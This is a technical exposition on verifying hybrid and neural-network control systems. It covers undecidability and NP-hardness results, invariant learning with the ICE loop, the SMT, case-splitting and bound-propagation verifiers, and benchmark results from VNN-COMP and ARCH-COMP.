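Prajna notes that safety is undecidable even for very simple classes of hybrid systems. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every system in such a class, whether it is safe.

The proof uses a hybrid system to simulate a counter machine, a program with two whole-number counters, m and n, that can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or test whether it is zero. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that such machines can compute anything an ordinary computer can, so no algorithm can determine in general whether one of them ever halts. The hybrid system has one mode for each line of the program and two real variables, a = 2⁻ᵐ and b = 2⁻ⁿ. A switch between modes halves a to add 1 to m and doubles a to subtract 1, and m is zero exactly when a = 1. If the mode for the halting line is declared unsafe, the hybrid system is safe if and only if the program never halts,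 so an algorithm that decided safety would also decide halting.

Theorems from the 1990s show more precisely which systems have decidable safety. Alur and Dill proved that safety is decidable if every continuous variable is a clock running at the same constant speed, and switches can only reset clocks and compare them with fixed numbers. Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya showed that adding one stopwatch, a clock that can pause and resume, makes safety undecidable. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli studied systems that move at a constant velocity within each of finitely many flat-sided regions. They showed that safety is decidable for these systems in two dimensions but undecidable in three.

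These results limit the learner more than the verifier. For a system whose steps are piecewise linear with rational coefficients, a solver can always determine whether a given linear formula describes an invariant. If every safe system of this kind had such an invariant, one could search through all formulas and, in parallel, through all runs in order of length. The first search would succeed on every safe system and the second on every unsafe one, which would decide safety, and that is impossible. Some safe systems therefore have no invariant that a linear formula can express, even though their reachable states form an invariant. The same argument applies to any language of formulas that a computer can list and always check, so ICE's assumption that the candidate class contains an invariant can fail however rich the class is.

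Ordinary programs face the same limit, since a counter machine is a program, but the physical version depends on perfect precision. Telling a counter at 50 from one at 51 means distinguishing 2⁻⁵⁰ from 2⁻⁵¹. They differ by less than a millionth of a billionth, and errors in any real sensor or motor would hide that difference. For smooth motion without switches, Ratschan's second theorem shows how a margin against such errors helps. If a system is robustly safe and its safe states form a bounded region, the states it can reach within some finite time, under small disturbances, already form an invariant.

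## Why learned components are harder to verify than hand-written code

An invariant proves a system safe whether an engineer wrote its controller or a training algorithm produced it, and the verifier performs the same three checks either way. Researchers still expect neural networks to be harder to verify than hand-written code, for four reasons. Code preserves some of its author's reasoning, which a network's weights lack. A network can split into an enormous number of linear cases. Retraining may change a network's behaviour everywhere, whereas an engineer can repair code in one place. And networks often do jobs that nobody could write down a rule for. Each reason is partly right, but in one respect the theory suggests the opposite.

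### What a program's author leaves behind

An engineer might write the controller with the limited push like this:

```
limit := 1
if x > limit:         push := -limit
else if x < -limit:   push := limit
else:                 push := -x
```

The network u = 1 − max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 1) computes the same push as the code. But a tool that reads the code can collect the conditions "x > 1" and "x < −1" and pass them to a decision-tree learner as candidate tests, and a human reader can learn from the name "limit" what the number is for. Neider observes that programmers often have adequate invariants in mind as they write code, even if they find it hard to express them as formulas. In the three-line program, the assertion already contained the invariant "x ≤ 12".

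Dividing a program into functions helps even more. If each function has a contract, the tool can verify the functions one at a time. At each call, the tool checks the called function's precondition and then assumes its postcondition. This replaces one huge formula with many small ones. One can also split a network between layers, but nobody decided what the fifty or so numbers passed between the two parts should satisfy, so somebody would have to discover that contract first.

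Weights do have some usable structure. The two-neuron network has kinks at −1 and 1, the same thresholds as the code's conditions, and a tool can calculate them from the weights. But a trained network with nearly the same behaviour might have forty neurons and kinks at 0.93, 1.02 and so on, none of which means much alone. A verifier can also use the fact that every operation is a weighted sum or a max(0, z), in a fixed order, with no pointers.

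Hand-written code also does not always contain the number a proof needs. The distance of 5 beyond which the machine runs away appears in neither the code nor the network, because it depends on the plant as well. The conditions a programmer writes in the code help verify the controller, but a proof about the closed loop must also account for the plant.

### Two to the power n

For any given input, a ReLU neuron is either active and outputs its weighted sum, or inactive and outputs 0. Fixing which neurons are active makes the network a single linear function on a region with flat sides. Linear programming can then quickly determine whether that region contains an input that violates the specification. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, called activation patterns. The two-neuron controller has four, of which three occur: x below −1, x between −1 and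 1, and x above 1. The fourth would require x to be both below −1 and above 1.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm solves them in every case. Katz and colleagues claimed the result in 2017, but their proof had gaps. They proposed guessing a violating input and running the network on it, without showing that the input could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the activation pattern, which takes one bit per neuron, and use linear programming to check whether a violating input produces it. Their proof also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of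 ReLUs stays below a fixed bound.

To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, one translates a known hard puzzle into a network. The usual puzzle, 3SAT, consists of clauses such as "a, or not b, or c", and asks for a choice of true and false that satisfies every clause. The difficulty is that a network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, handles this with four neurons per clause:

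- Each of the clause's three terms has a value v between 0 and 1. One neuron per term computes max(0, v − 1/2), and the network adds 2/3 of the result to its output.
- The fourth neuron computes max(0, a − 1/3), where a is the average of the three values, and the network subtracts the result.

If k of the terms are true, the first three neurons add k/3 to the output. The fourth subtracts (k − 1)/3, or nothing if k = 0. A satisfied clause therefore contributes 1/3 and an unsatisfied one 0. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so with m clauses, the output reaches m/3 if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always quickly prove that the output stays below m/3, or find an input where it doesn't, would solve 3SAT quickly.

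Sälzer and Lange find the problem NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and separately for networks whose weights take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) treats the first case as still open, and proves it hard for any region of inputs that contains an open set, however small.

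Soltanalian shows that such networks stay hard to verify when a little random noise is added to their weights, so the difficulty doesn't depend on weights of exactly 2/3 or 1/2. By contrast, adding a little noise to the numbers in a linear program removes the bad cases for the simplex method. The proof uses puzzles with m clauses in which either every clause can hold at once or at least a tenth of them always fail. Telling these two cases apart is still NP-hard, and they differ by at least m/30 in the network's output. The total effect of random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 on every weight also grows in proportion to m, but it is smaller than this gap, and the probability that it changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8). Unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP quickly, no sound and complete verifier is therefore fast on average over the noise for every starting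 network. Soltanalian adds that the theorem doesn't show that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

### How many cases a real network has

A common measure of size in this field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural networks have 300 ReLUs each, in six layers of 50, and five inputs such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. The number of linear cases depends greatly on how one counts:

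| Count for 300 ReLUs and five inputs | Linear cases |
|---|---|
| All combinations of active and inactive, 2³⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| Upper limit with five inputs, roughly 50³⁰ | 10⁵¹ |
| Typical network, roughly 300⁵/5! | 2 × 10¹⁰ |

The middle row follows from a bound in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025). In a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer, the number of linear regions grows no faster than n^((ℓ−1)d). If d and ℓ are fixed, this is a polynomial in n, so even brute-force search takes polynomial time. But the exponent grows with the number of inputs and layers, and Froese and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption about 3SAT, that no algorithm can do essentially better than brute force on every network.

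The last row comes from Hanin and Rolnick (2019), *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. They prove that, for random weights and under mild conditions, the average number of patterns in a network with n neurons grows like n raised to the number of inputs, however deep the network is. They also trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the regions on flat two-dimensional slices through the inputs. The count began near n²/2, dipped, recovered, and never grew exponentially. It stayed low even when they trained networks to memorise random data, which should favour as many regions as possible. These results are evidence about typical networks, not a guarantee, because the constants in the theorem could in principle grow during training.

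Checking twenty billion cases at a thousandth of a second each would take about eight months, so practical verifiers have to avoid going through them one by one. The low count also depends on having few inputs. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, more than the number of neurons in an ACAS Xu network, and Hanin and Rolnick's bound then goes back to 2ⁿ. A controller with one input, like the one in the example, typically has a number of pieces proportional to its number of neurons, as *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) shows. The worst case is still hard, since Froese and colleagues prove NP-hardness for a single input if the network may be arbitrarily deep.

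A ReLU network with n neurons is a program with n lines of the form "if z < 0, set z to 0". It has up to 2ⁿ paths, but so does any program with n if-statements in a row, so the number of paths alone doesn't distinguish networks from code. The difference is how much a verifier can ignore. In ordinary code, many branches have no effect on the property being verified, and *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes modelling a conventional system as mainly a matter of leaving out irrelevant details. In a fully connected network, each neuron's condition depends on every neuron in the previous layer, so a verifier can rarely leave one out.

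### Repairing code and retraining a network

Suppose the example machine gets a stronger motor, and its engineers want a harder push far out on the positive side. In the code, they change the line for "x > limit" and nothing else happens anywhere else. In the network, suppose that retraining changes one weight, from 1 to 1.1:

u = 1 − 1.1·max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 1).

For x above 1, the closed loop now takes x to 1.1·x − 1.1, so the machine returns from any distance below 11, whereas before it diverged beyond 5. But the neuron max(0, x + 1) is active at every x above −1, so the change also affects states near the set point. There, the next state is now 0.1·x − 0.1, and the machine comes to rest at about −0.11 instead of 0. The stability proof with V(x) = |x| no longer holds, since a machine at 0.05 moves to −0.095, which is further from the set point. The safety proof still holds because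 |x| ≤ 3.75 is still an inductive invariant.

Both proofs had to be checked again to find out which one still held. Seshia and colleagues conclude that verification of a system that keeps learning in use must either allow for future changes in advance or be repeated as the system changes. They base this on how learning systems work and don't measure how often retraining breaks a proof. The example suggests that the old invariant is at least worth trying first. If it passes, the new proof needs one round of checking and no search.

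Retraining a network makes the old counterexamples less reliable. Initial states, which the invariant must include, and unsafe states, which it must exclude, remain valid examples as long as the specification stays the same. The implication pairs can't be relied on, because they record steps of the old closed loop. The pair (5.5, 5.6) was correct before retraining, but the machine now goes from 5.5 to 4.95. A verifier that reused the old pair would be dishonest in the ICE sense, because it would rule out −4 ≤ x ≤ 5.5, which is a correct invariant of the new loop. After an edit to one branch of hand-written code, pairs that start in other branches stay valid, and the code shows which ones they are.

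Code repairs aren't automatically local either. If a function's new body still meets its old contract, the proofs of its callers remain valid, but otherwise they may all fail. A network could also have a contract, for instance that the push on the right always lies between certain limits. A retrained network that still met this contract would leave the rest of the proof intact.

Another way to avoid repeated proofs would be to prove once that every network whose weights lie within certain limits is safe. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that this can be harder than checking one network. Deciding whether some permitted choice of weights causes a fault can be as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class of problems reducible to that one contains all of NP and is probably larger. One source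 of the difficulty is that unknown weights in successive layers are multiplied together, whereas the weights of a finished network are known numbers. The hardness proof relies on a way to force two weights to be equal. The difficulty is unknown when each weight can vary independently within its own interval.

### Jobs without a written rule

Seshia and colleagues ask how to specify the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects. No formula defines what a person looks like in an image. If one existed, engineers could have programmed it instead of using a network.

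The lack of a specification is an obstacle to proving anything about a learned component that recognises people, but it comes from the task rather than the network. A hand-written recogniser would lack one too. Comparing a learned vision system with a hand-written brake controller therefore compares two tasks as well as two ways of implementing them. Many learned controllers don't have this problem. The requirement that |x| stay below 6 is equally clear whether a network or four lines of code compute the push.

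### Undecidable programs and decidable networks

In terms of computability, hand-written code is harder to verify than learned components. By Rice's theorem, which Neider cites, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. A feedforward network has no loops, because data only pass forward from layer to layer. If it uses ReLUs and its inputs lie in a bounded region with flat sides, a brute-force check of all 2ⁿ activation patterns always ends with the right answer. A network also has none of the arrays, lists and trees that often take programs outside the decidable logics.

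Designers can also make a network easier to check by keeping it small, or by training it so that most neurons never switch between active and inactive over the inputs that matter. Neurons that never switch add no cases. For |x| < 1, for example, the two-neuron controller has one neuron that is always active and one that is always inactive, so it has only one linear piece. Designers can also restrict the network's form. Froese and colleagues show that for input-convex networks, whose output is a convex function of the input, a polynomial-time algorithm can compute one measure of how fast the output can change, a task that is NP-hard for general networks.

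This advantage is most certain for ReLU networks. *Verisig* (2018) presents a tool for networks that use smooth S-shaped functions instead of max(0, z). It proves that checking these networks is decidable when they have one hidden layer. For deeper networks, the proof depends on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials.

The claim that networks are harder to verify is about the systems people actually want to verify, since programs are harder in the worst case. Most of these programs are far from the worst case, because a programmer had a reason to expect each one to work, and a proof can often follow that reason. Training adjusts a network's weights until it does well on examples, which doesn't give a proof any such reason to follow.

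### The network inside the loop

A controller runs repeatedly in a closed loop, which removes the theoretical advantage. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide whether a system with a ReLU controller ever reaches a given set of states. This holds even for a trivial plant whose next state is the controller's output.

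Like the proof for hybrid systems, theirs simulates a counter machine, whose halting no algorithm can predict, but this time the network does the work. The state consists of three numbers: the current line p of the program and the two counters, c and d. To execute line number k, the network first has to recognise that p = k. A simple way to do this is the expression

s = max(0, p − k + 1) − 2·max(0, p − k) + max(0, p − k − 1),

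which is 1 when p = k and 0 at every other whole number. The instructions are then easy to write:

- To add 1 to c, the network outputs c + s.
- To subtract 1 without going below zero, it outputs max(0, c − s).
- To jump to line j if c is zero, it uses max(0, s − c), which is 1 only if p = k and c = 0. The next line is p + s + (j − k − 1)·max(0, s − c), which equals j if the jump happens and k + 1 if it doesn't.

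One network encodes all the lines of the program in parallel, and at each step only the current line has any effect. The system reaches the line for halting if and only if the program halts. Schilling and Zimmermann's network has three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. A single wide hidden layer also works, but the network then takes seven passes to simulate one step.

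These counters can grow without limit, while a real plant's variables stay in some range, but bounding the values doesn't by itself restore decidability. Schilling and Zimmermann cite a 1991 theorem in which Siegelmann and Sontag proved undecidability for networks whose neurons cut off at 1, so all values stay between 0 and 1.

Stability has the same problem even with a linear plant. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) proves that no algorithm can decide whether such a system settles at its target from every starting point. The proof uses the fact that two ReLUs can express a saturated signal, which stops growing at a fixed limit. The network with the limited push works the same way.

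The loop causes the undecidability, even without a neural network. Schilling and coauthors had earlier encoded the same counter machines in systems controlled by a decision tree with tests of the form "x ≤ c", which is about as readable as a controller can be. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that the problem is undecidable regardless of the controller if the plant's own motion is nonlinear, as it is for the aircraft in ACAS Xu.

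Part of the advantage remains if the plant is piecewise linear. In that case, k steps of the closed loop amount to one larger network with k copies of the controller, so an algorithm can decide whether the system reaches an unsafe state within k steps. Trying k = 1, 2, 3, ... will eventually find any unsafe run. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for a somewhat wider class of plants. If the system is safe, however, the search never ends, and proving safety requires something like an invariant. The verifier can still check any linear candidate, as it can for other piecewise linear systems, but the learner may never find one that works.

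### Learned and conventional controllers under the same tool

Worst-case theorems don't show how conventional and neural-network controllers compare in practice. In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) compared two versions of eight systems, including a cruise control, a wind turbine and a rocket landing. One version of each system had a conventional controller, and the other had a neural network trained by trial and error. Yusuf and Gaaloul describe their comparison as the first of its kind.

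All sixteen models were diagrams in Simulink, a program in which engineers build control systems from connected blocks. Yusuf and Gaaloul counted the blocks involved in control and computation, and report that the learned versions had 25.7 per cent more of them and 20.5 per cent more connections. The averages in their table, 141.5 blocks against 116.5 and 312 connections against 274.25, give increases of 21.5 and 13.8 per cent. But the learned lane-keeping system had only 86 such blocks, against 219 in the conventional one, and the learned chemical reactor was also slightly smaller. Block counts also leave out the network's weights, which a verifier has to deal with.

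They then ran S-TaLiRo, a tool that repeatedly simulates a system with different input signals, searching for one that violates a requirement. They applied it to both versions of a fuel controller, a wind turbine and a steam condenser, with eight requirements in all and 30 runs of up to 300 attempts each. On the steam condenser, they also compared four training methods.

| | Conventional | Learned |
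|---|---|---|
| Runs that found a violation, average of 30 | 26.25 | 18.25 |
| Requirements violated, of 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Steam condenser: runs that found a violation, of 30 | 30 | 24 to 29 |
| Steam condenser: average time | 0.2 s | 59 to 86 s |

(For the number of violated requirements, one of the paper's tables has 8 and 6 instead of 7 and 5.)

Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that S-TaLiRo is less effective on learned controllers. But it may find fewer violations in them because they have fewer, and finding none does not prove a controller safe. On the steam condenser, where the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 for five seconds, every controller violated the requirement. The search found a violation in the conventional controller within 0.2 seconds in all 30 runs, which suggests that this controller fails on almost any input. The learned ones may fail only on unusual inputs, which would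 make them better controllers and their faults harder to find. Some of the extra time spent searching them may also come from simulating the network. Separating these explanations would require planting the same faults in both versions and counting how many S-TaLiRo finds. The study compares how easily one search method finds faults in the two kinds of controller, not how hard they are to prove safe.

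### Tools in their infancy

Neider wrote in 2022 that the development of efficient tools for reasoning about statistical models was "still in its infancy". He argued that proving AI reliable was difficult because machine-learning models differ drastically from conventional hardware and software, and because intelligent systems mix many kinds of components, so a complete proof needs methods from several fields.

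Three years later, *A Gentle Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Neider, 2025), the summary of a talk, described a rapidly evolving field with numerous new techniques for verifying networks on their own. Neider still called the defects of neural networks "notoriously difficult to detect and correct" and the use of these networks in safety-critical settings a substantial challenge. Soltanalian (July 2026) credits competitions between verification tools with continuing progress, but notes that difficulty still varies substantially between benchmarks.

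## How a candidate proof is checked against a neural network

For the machine with the limited push, one line of arithmetic showed that |x| ≤ 3.75 is an inductive invariant. A verifier has to establish the same thing from the network's weights. The start and separation checks don't involve the controller here, so the work lies in the step check. The verifier searches for a state x with

|x| ≤ 3.75 and |1.2·x + u(x)| > 3.75,

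where u(x) = 1 − max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 1). If the certificate is a neural network too, all three checks become searches of this kind.

Verifiers mostly use one of three methods: SMT solving over the real numbers, splitting the network into its linear cases, or computing bounds on its output. Comparing them for use in the ICE loop involves more than speed, because a method that rejects a candidate without a true counterexample can violate the loop's honesty or progress requirement.

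### Solvers with a tolerance

An SMT solver for real arithmetic accepts the formula unchanged, including its nonlinear terms. Such terms are common. A pendulum's equation of motion contains the sine of its angle, and many networks use a smooth S-shaped function such as tanh. A solver can in principle decide any formula built from polynomials, though the time needed may grow very quickly with the number of variables. No algorithm can decide every formula that contains sines.

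The solver dReal gets around this by giving up some exactness. It keeps a box of states that might contain a solution, uses the constraints to shrink the box, and cuts the box in two when it can't shrink it further. For example, if the set is x between 1 and 3.75, a step leaves it on the right only if 1.2·x − 1 > 3.75, which requires x above 3.95. No x in the set is that large, so the box shrinks to nothing and this part of the proof is done. With 5.5 in place of 3.75, the box shrinks to the states between about 5.42 and 5.5, which are real counterexamples.

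dReal could keep cutting boxes forever, so the user sets a tolerance δ at which it stops. It then returns either "unsatisfiable", an exact answer meaning that no counterexample exists, or "δ-satisfiable", which means only that a counterexample exists if every constraint is relaxed by up to δ.

The candidate |x| ≤ 5 is a correct invariant, because a machine at 5 stays at 5. But with δ = 0.001, dReal may return x = 5 as a counterexample, since the next state, 5, exceeds 5 − δ = 4.999. If the verifier computes the true successor and sends the learner the pair (5, 5), the candidate already satisfies the pair, so the learner can propose it again and the loop loses the progress property. If the verifier instead treats the relaxed solution as real and sends (5, 5.001), it rules out a correct invariant and loses the honesty property. A tolerance of 0.001 is small enough to avoid the problem for |x|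 ≤ 4.9, where the largest next state is 4.88, but no positive tolerance is small enough for |x| ≤ 5.

### One linear case at a time

If the network uses ReLUs and the plant is piecewise linear, an exact answer is possible. Marabou, the successor to a tool by Katz and colleagues, is the best-known verifier of this type. In the example, a step out to the right would have to happen in one of three linear cases:

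- For x ≥ 1, the next state is 1.2·x − 1, which exceeds 3.75 only if x > 3.95.
- For x between −1 and 1, it is 0.2·x, which exceeds 3.75 only if x > 18.75.
- For x ≤ −1, it is 1.2·x + 1, which exceeds 3.75 only if x > 2.29.

No state in the candidate meets any of these requirements, and the same holds on the left side by symmetry. For the candidate |x| ≤ 5.5, the case x ≥ 1 has a solution, and the verifier returns the pair (5.5, 5.6).

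A larger network has too many cases to list, so Marabou delays splitting neurons into active and inactive cases for as long as it can. It treats a neuron's output r as a variable constrained only by linear facts, such as r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z, where z is the neuron's weighted sum. If linear programming finds no solution to this looser problem, the original has none either. If it finds one in which r differs from max(0, z), Marabou tries to repair the values and splits the neuron only when repairs keep failing. Bounds on the inputs can also show that a neuron never switches, so it doesn't need to be split. Mixed-integer programming, a related method, represents the choice between active and inactive as a variable that must be 0 or 1.

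In exact arithmetic, this method always ends with either a proof or a true counterexample, which is all the ICE loop needs from it. However, the problem is NP-complete, so the method can be slow, and it can't handle the dynamics of a pendulum.

### Bounds that keep track of x

Bound propagation starts from a range of inputs and computes a range that is certain to contain the output. The simplest version uses plain intervals. Take the states with 2 ≤ x ≤ 3.75:

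| Quantity | Plain interval |
|---|---|
| max(0, x + 1) | 3 to 4.75 |
| max(0, x − 1) | 1 to 2.75 |
| u(x) | −2.75 to 0.75 |
| 1.2·x | 2.4 to 4.5 |
| next x | −0.35 to 5.25 |

The last interval reaches beyond 3.75, so it doesn't prove the step condition. It doesn't refute the condition either, because no state in the range leads to 5.25. That value combines x = 3.75 in one neuron with x = 2 in the other, but both neurons receive the same x.

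Keeping each quantity as an expression in x solves this problem. Both neurons are active, so u(x) = 1 − (x + 1) + (x − 1) = −1. The next state, 1.2·x − 1, lies between 1.4 and 3.5, which proves the step for the whole range.

Plain intervals would also complete the check after enough splitting. Their error on each side equals the width of the range, and near 3.75 the proof still works with an error of 0.25. Seven pieces of that width cover the states from 2 to 3.75. But splitting each of 12 state variables into seven gives about 14 billion pieces, so tight bounds matter a great deal for larger systems.

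Keeping the expression linear takes more work when a neuron can be either active or inactive. Suppose its weighted sum z lies between l < 0 and h > 0. The graph of max(0, z) then lies below the straight line that joins its two ends:

max(0, z) ≤ h·(z − l)/(h − l).

From below, any line α·z with α between 0 and 1 will do. The choice of α can decide the outcome. Take the whole candidate at once, from −3.75 to 3.75, where both neurons can switch. With α = 0 for both, the upper bound on the next state comes out at 8.25, which is useless. With α = 1 for the neuron max(0, x + 1), the bound becomes

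next x ≤ 1.2·x + 1 − (x + 1) + 0.367·(x + 3.75),

which is at most 3.5. The lower bound is −3.5, so one pass over the network proves the step condition for every state in the set.

When no choice of lines gives tight enough bounds, the verifier uses branch and bound. It splits the range, bounds each part separately, and splits again only the parts it has not yet proved. In the example, after one split at x = 0, even α = 0 gives tight enough bounds: the next state lies between 0 and 3.5 on the right half and between −3.5 and 1 on the left half.

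The tool α,β-CROWN combines these steps. It searches for the best slopes α by gradient ascent. It can split on a neuron's sign as well as on the input, and it uses a second set of numbers, β, to include the assumed sign in the bounds. Most of this is simple arithmetic on large arrays, which graphics processors do quickly. The tool took first place among 13 in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Its developers add that it also uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, so the methods are not strictly separate.

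Bound propagation also works for smooth networks and for continuous motion, though the condition then contains products. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, apply it to control barrier functions. These are barrier certificates for a machine whose controller isn't fixed yet, and they require that at every state in the set, some permitted input keeps the machine inside. The condition multiplies the slope of B by the velocity, and if B is a network, its slope is itself a product with one factor per layer. A product a·b isn't linear, but if a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀, then (a − a₀)·(b − b₀) can't be negative, so

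a·b ≥ a₀·b + b₀·a − a₀·b₀.

The right-hand side is linear in a and b, and applying this rule layer by layer gives linear bounds on the whole condition.

Vertovec and colleagues cover the state space with triangles, or their counterparts in higher dimensions, and compute an upper and a lower bound on the condition's value in each. If the lower bound is never negative, the condition holds throughout the triangle. If the upper bound is negative at some state, that state is a true counterexample. Otherwise the bounds are too loose to decide, and the procedure splits the triangle at its longest edge and checks the pieces. Most splits occur where the condition's value is close to zero.

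### When a verifier cannot decide

All these methods are sound in exact arithmetic, so an acceptance means that no counterexample exists. They differ in what a refusal contains:

| Method | What it returns without a proof | Can it end undecided? |
|---|---|---|
| SMT solving with tolerance δ | a state that may violate the condition only up to δ | yes, when the margin is smaller than δ |
| Splitting into linear cases | a true counterexample | only if time runs out |
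| Bounds without splitting | usually nothing | often |
| Bounds with branch and bound | a true counterexample | if time runs out, or with smooth functions if there is no margin |

If a check returns "unknown" and the loop discards the candidate, it may discard a correct invariant. If the loop keeps the candidate without giving the learner a new example, the learner will propose it again. The usual response is to allow more time, more splits or a smaller δ, which helps only if the check was inconclusive for lack of computation or precision.

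The inventors of ICE met this problem with programs whose verification conditions are undecidable. *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines* (Neider, Garg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which the verifier reports what it failed to prove. One example is a program that builds an array B as the inverse of an array A. The learner may use two statements about the end of the program. The first says that A[B[x]] = x for every index x. This is true, but the solver can't prove it because it tries statements about all indices at only a few of them. The second statement adds a condition that is always true and serves only to make the solver try the right indices.

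The learner proposes b₁ for the loop and both b₂ and b₃ for the end. The proof fails, and the failed attempt shows that the verifier cannot prove b₂ from b₁ alone. This is non-provability information. Neider and colleagues show how to turn it into an ordinary implication pair, whose members are rows of truth values for b₁, b₂ and b₃ instead of program states, so existing ICE learners can use it without being modified. In the next round, the learner drops b₂ and keeps b₃, and the proof succeeds.

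The report ruled out b₂, a true statement, so the verifier was dishonest by the original definition. Neider and colleagues relax the definition to require only that no report rules out an invariant that this verifier could prove. They show that the loop finds such an invariant if one exists and the learner has finitely many statements to combine. The proof requires the verifier to have a property they call normality, which means that when the verifier fails to prove a claim, it also fails to prove every claim with a stronger conclusion or weaker assumptions. They explicitly exclude solvers that time out or give up.

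The paper tests the method on programs that manipulate lists and trees and on specifications with "for all" statements, not on neural networks. The network verifiers in the competitions report only whether a property is proved, violated or unknown, so they don't return this kind of information. It can, however, be derived from the bounds that bound propagation computes. Suppose the learner builds its sets from fixed cells, one of them [2, 3.75], and the verifier uses plain intervals without splitting. The interval it computes for this cell, from −0.35 to 5.25, implies that this verifier can prove a set containing the cell only if the set also contains every cell that touches the interval. This gives the learner an implication between cells rather than a pair of states. The implication excludes |x| ≤ 3.75, a correct invariant that this verifier can't prove.

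Branch and bound makes such an implication unreliable, because one more split may produce the missing proof. A time limit can also break normality, because the verifier may run out of time on one set but succeed on a larger set whose shape is easier to verify. Extending the guarantee to networks would require fixing the cells and the effort per cell in advance, and giving up some of what makes the best tools fast.

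### How large a system can be

Vertovec and colleagues tested their method on six systems with two to four state variables. The certificates were tanh networks. Wherever a comparison was possible, the researchers gave dReal the same trained network. They used a desktop computer with one GTX 1060 graphics card.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
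| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | no comparison |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | no comparison |

Bound propagation proved all six certificates and was more than 300 times as fast as dReal on the two that dReal also finished. The number of neurons explains little of the variation in bound propagation's running times. A certificate with 128 neurons needed over three million regions and 36 minutes, while the one with 512 neurons needed about nine thousand regions. At this size, the number of state variables and how much of the space barely satisfies the condition probably matter more.

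VNN-COMP, an annual competition since 2020, tests verifiers on networks outside any loop. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an edition with eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 edition had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 separate questions. Two of the benchmarks ask about certificates for controlled systems, and they are among the smallest:

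| Benchmark in 2026 | Inputs | Network parameters | Average time limit per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability of a quadrotor (LSNC-ReLU) | 6 | 275 | 27 s |
| Neural certificates for control (cersyve) | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1.5 min |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 2 min |
| Image classification (VGGNet16) | 150,000 | 138 million | 20 min |

The image network is more than 30,000 times the size of the largest control certificate, but each check on it is narrower. The verifier tests whether small changes to one given picture, sometimes to a single pixel, can change its classification, whereas a certificate has to hold at every state in a region, including states far apart.

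The quadrotor benchmark also replaces the drone's law of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate it, so that ReLUs are the only nonlinear operations in the question. A proof then applies only to the imitation, and extending it to the drone would require a bound on the difference between the two. VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the competition's specification language, may make such replacements less necessary because it allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one question. The old version could not express a property that applies the same network twice, such as a comparison of B(f(x)) with B(x) when B is a network.

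Another competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for whole loops with neural controllers. Its tools compute reachable sets and don't look for invariants. A tool starts from the set of initial states, encloses every output the controller could give, encloses the plant's motion until the next control step, and repeats. The result covers a fixed length of time. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give times for four tools on 12 benchmarks, among them these:

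| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden neurons | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 500 | 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
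| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | undecided | no result | undecided |

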